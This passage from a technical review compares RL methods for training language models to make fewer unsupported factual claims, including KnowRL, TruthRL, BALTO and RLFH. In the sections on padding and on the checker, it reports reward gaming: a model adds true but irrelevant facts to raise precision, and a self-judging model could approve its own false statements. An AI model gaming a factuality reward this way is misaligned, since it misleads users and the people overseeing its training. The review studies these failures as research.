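The paper's main result, a 23.1-point drop in the share of unsupported claims, comes from the model rewarded for precision and relevance but not detail. Some of that drop came before reinforcement learning, when imitating the examples raised precision to 55.9 percent. Even so, training with a single score per answer roughly halved the number of unsupported claims, while the number of supported claims rose by 23 percent.

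The extra detail may come from the "+1" in the first term, which prevents division by zero. One verified claim scores 1/2 and ten score 10/11, so the precision term already rewards longer lists of true claims.

The table also shows the effect of padding. The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision but the least popular answers, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A check for truth alone would approve all of them. BALTO has the same problem when an answer contains an error, because it gives positive credit to every true claim, relevant or not.

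*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's reasoning into factual claims and checks each one against a knowledge base, but it averages the verdicts into a single score, the share of claims supported. It adds this to a score for the required format and a score for the final answer, which is 2 if right, 1 if the model declines to answer and −1 if wrong.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave wrong answers to 78.0 percent of 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, before training and 57.7 percent after. Its refusals rose from 20.3 to 40.7 percent, which accounts for the entire drop in wrong answers. It answered about five questions correctly both times.

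The fact checks contributed little to the drop in wrong answers. With only the format and answer scores, wrong answers fell to 60.7 percent. With only the format and fact scores, they were at 80.7 percent, slightly above the original rate. The score for declining mattered more. A guess that is right with probability $p$ scores $3p-1$ on average, so declining, which scores 1, is better whenever $p$ is below two thirds. When Ren and colleagues changed the score for declining to −1, guessing always scored at least as well, and wrong answers stayed at 78.7 percent. The fact score may still have improved the reasoning, where the share of supported facts rose during training.

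**TruthRL** keeps the incentive to abstain but does not check claims separately. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on short factual questions, giving 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". An answer to such a question usually makes only one claim, so scoring the answer also checks the claim.

The arithmetic of guessing predicts what happens when the reward for abstaining changes. A guess earns $2p-1$ on average, so it pays if $p$ is above one half when abstaining earns 0, and above three quarters when it earns 0.5. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt:

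| Reward for abstaining | A guess pays if $p$ exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and reduced right ones by less than four points. Raising it further reduced right answers by another 6.1 points and wrong ones by only 3.6. When Ren and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with TruthRL for comparison, it gave 61.0 percent wrong answers on SimpleQA, close to the 57.7 percent with KnowRL.

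For short answers, a single score that distinguishes wrong answers from honest refusals seems to provide nearly all the benefit. Claim-level credit has more room to help with long answers, because a single score there combines the verdicts on many claims.

### Claims that no source covers

A checker often finds nothing about a claim either way. The methods treat this case very differently.

| Method | Effect of a claim that no source covers |
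|---|---|
| RLFH | Negative reward |
| FSPO | Same advantage as the whole answer |
| BALTO | −1, as for a contradicted claim |
| KnowRL and Meta's reward | Lowers the share of supported claims |
| Binary RAR | None |

Methods that allow claims the sources don't cover would probably miss the invented survey of 1901. No document contradicts a survey that never took place, so Binary RAR finds no error. Under FSPO, the survey claim gets positive credit whenever the answer does well, just as it would under equal credit. These checks work best for claims that a source contradicts, such as "the tower opened in 1899" when the source gives a different year.

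Penalizing every claim the source doesn't cover catches the survey, but it also penalizes true statements that the source leaves out. This makes sense if the user asked for a summary of a document, but for an open question it would teach the model to repeat what is easy to find. Li and colleagues designed BALTO for tasks that come with reference documents. They suggest adding a search step for other questions but have not tested this.

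### When the checker is wrong

Random mistakes by the checker mostly slow training down. If it flags the false date with probability $r$ and the true one with probability $f$, BALTO's average push on 1899 is $-0.21(r-f)\,\eta$, ignoring the small positive credits. This still discourages 1899 as long as the checker flags the false date more often than the true one.

Li and colleagues tested this by corrupting the labels. When they removed the penalty from 20 percent of the false tokens, the share of faithful financial responses fell from 92.5 to 87.5 percent. When they instead marked 20 percent of the true tokens as false, it fell to 76.5 percent. They conclude that wrongly penalizing true tokens does more damage, but there are also far more true tokens to mislabel. In a response with 60 true and 3 false tokens, the first change affects 0.6 tokens on average and the second affects 12. After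 the second change, four out of five penalties fall on true tokens, so it is surprising that training still worked as well as it did.

Systematic mistakes are more serious. If the source gives the wrong year, 1899, every update pushes the model toward that year, and more samples only make it more certain that the model will learn it. ConFiQA is deliberately designed this way, so an answer counts as faithful when it repeats the altered facts.

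A checker can also share the model's mistakes. In RLFH the model judges itself, and this worked at least as well on average as using a fixed copy of the original model. But Wen and colleagues warn that a model could write false statements and then approve them, which would be hard for people to notice. Checking claims against documents reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the model still decides which claims the documents support.

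The choice of checker can also change how much a model says. When a different model, DeepSeekV2-Lite, judged Llama's statements in RLFH, the number of correct facts in Llama's biographies fell from 17.7 to 5.7, and the number of wrong ones fell from 12.5 to 2.6. The share of correct statements still rose, so the run would look like a success if judged by that share alone.

Checking is also slow and expensive. The original version of VeriScore, the tool behind Meta's reward, took about two minutes per answer. Meta reduced this to under five seconds by running many checks at once on 32 GPUs, in addition to the 40 used for training. Human checking would cost around four dollars per answer. In BALTO's runs, computing the reward took about a third of the time in each training step, but finding the exact false tokens added only about 1 percent to the total time.

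### Errors that span several tokens

Token-level penalties can make a correct answer less likely, even when the error is as specific as a wrong year. If the wrong year is 1899, written as the tokens "18" and "99", BALTO penalizes both, although the right year also begins with "18". This does little harm if the model always writes "18" at that point, because no other token can gain probability from the penalty. But if it sometimes writes "the late 1880s" instead, the penalty on "18" makes the model less likely to give an exact year, even the right one.

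Marking more text as false makes this worse. When Li and colleagues penalized whole claims instead of only the wrong part, the share of faithful financial responses fell from 92.5 to 82.4 percent, and the share with as many claims as before fell from 57.9 to 46.8 percent. But some errors can't be narrowed down to a small part of the text. The whole sentence about the invented survey is false, and a misleading conclusion can follow from statements that are all true. Li and colleagues say their labels may be unreliable for implicit claims and for errors that depend on distant parts of the reasoning.

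Penalizing the wrong words also fails to discourage the earlier choice that led to them. In the hitchhiking example, only detailed answers gave a year. BALTO would penalize a wrong year, such as 1899, but not the opening words of the detailed answer. If the model has learned the right year, this is ideal because training corrects the date and keeps the detail. Otherwise, the penalty on 1899 shifts probability to other years, most of them also wrong, and training has to penalize each in turn until the model learns to leave the year out.

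A penalty on the whole answer directly affects the opening, since detailed answers then score lower on average, but it also discourages good detail. Li and colleagues suggest using BALTO's numbers as rewards in PPO, which would pass part of each penalty back to earlier tokens. They have not yet tested how well a critic would learn from these rewards.
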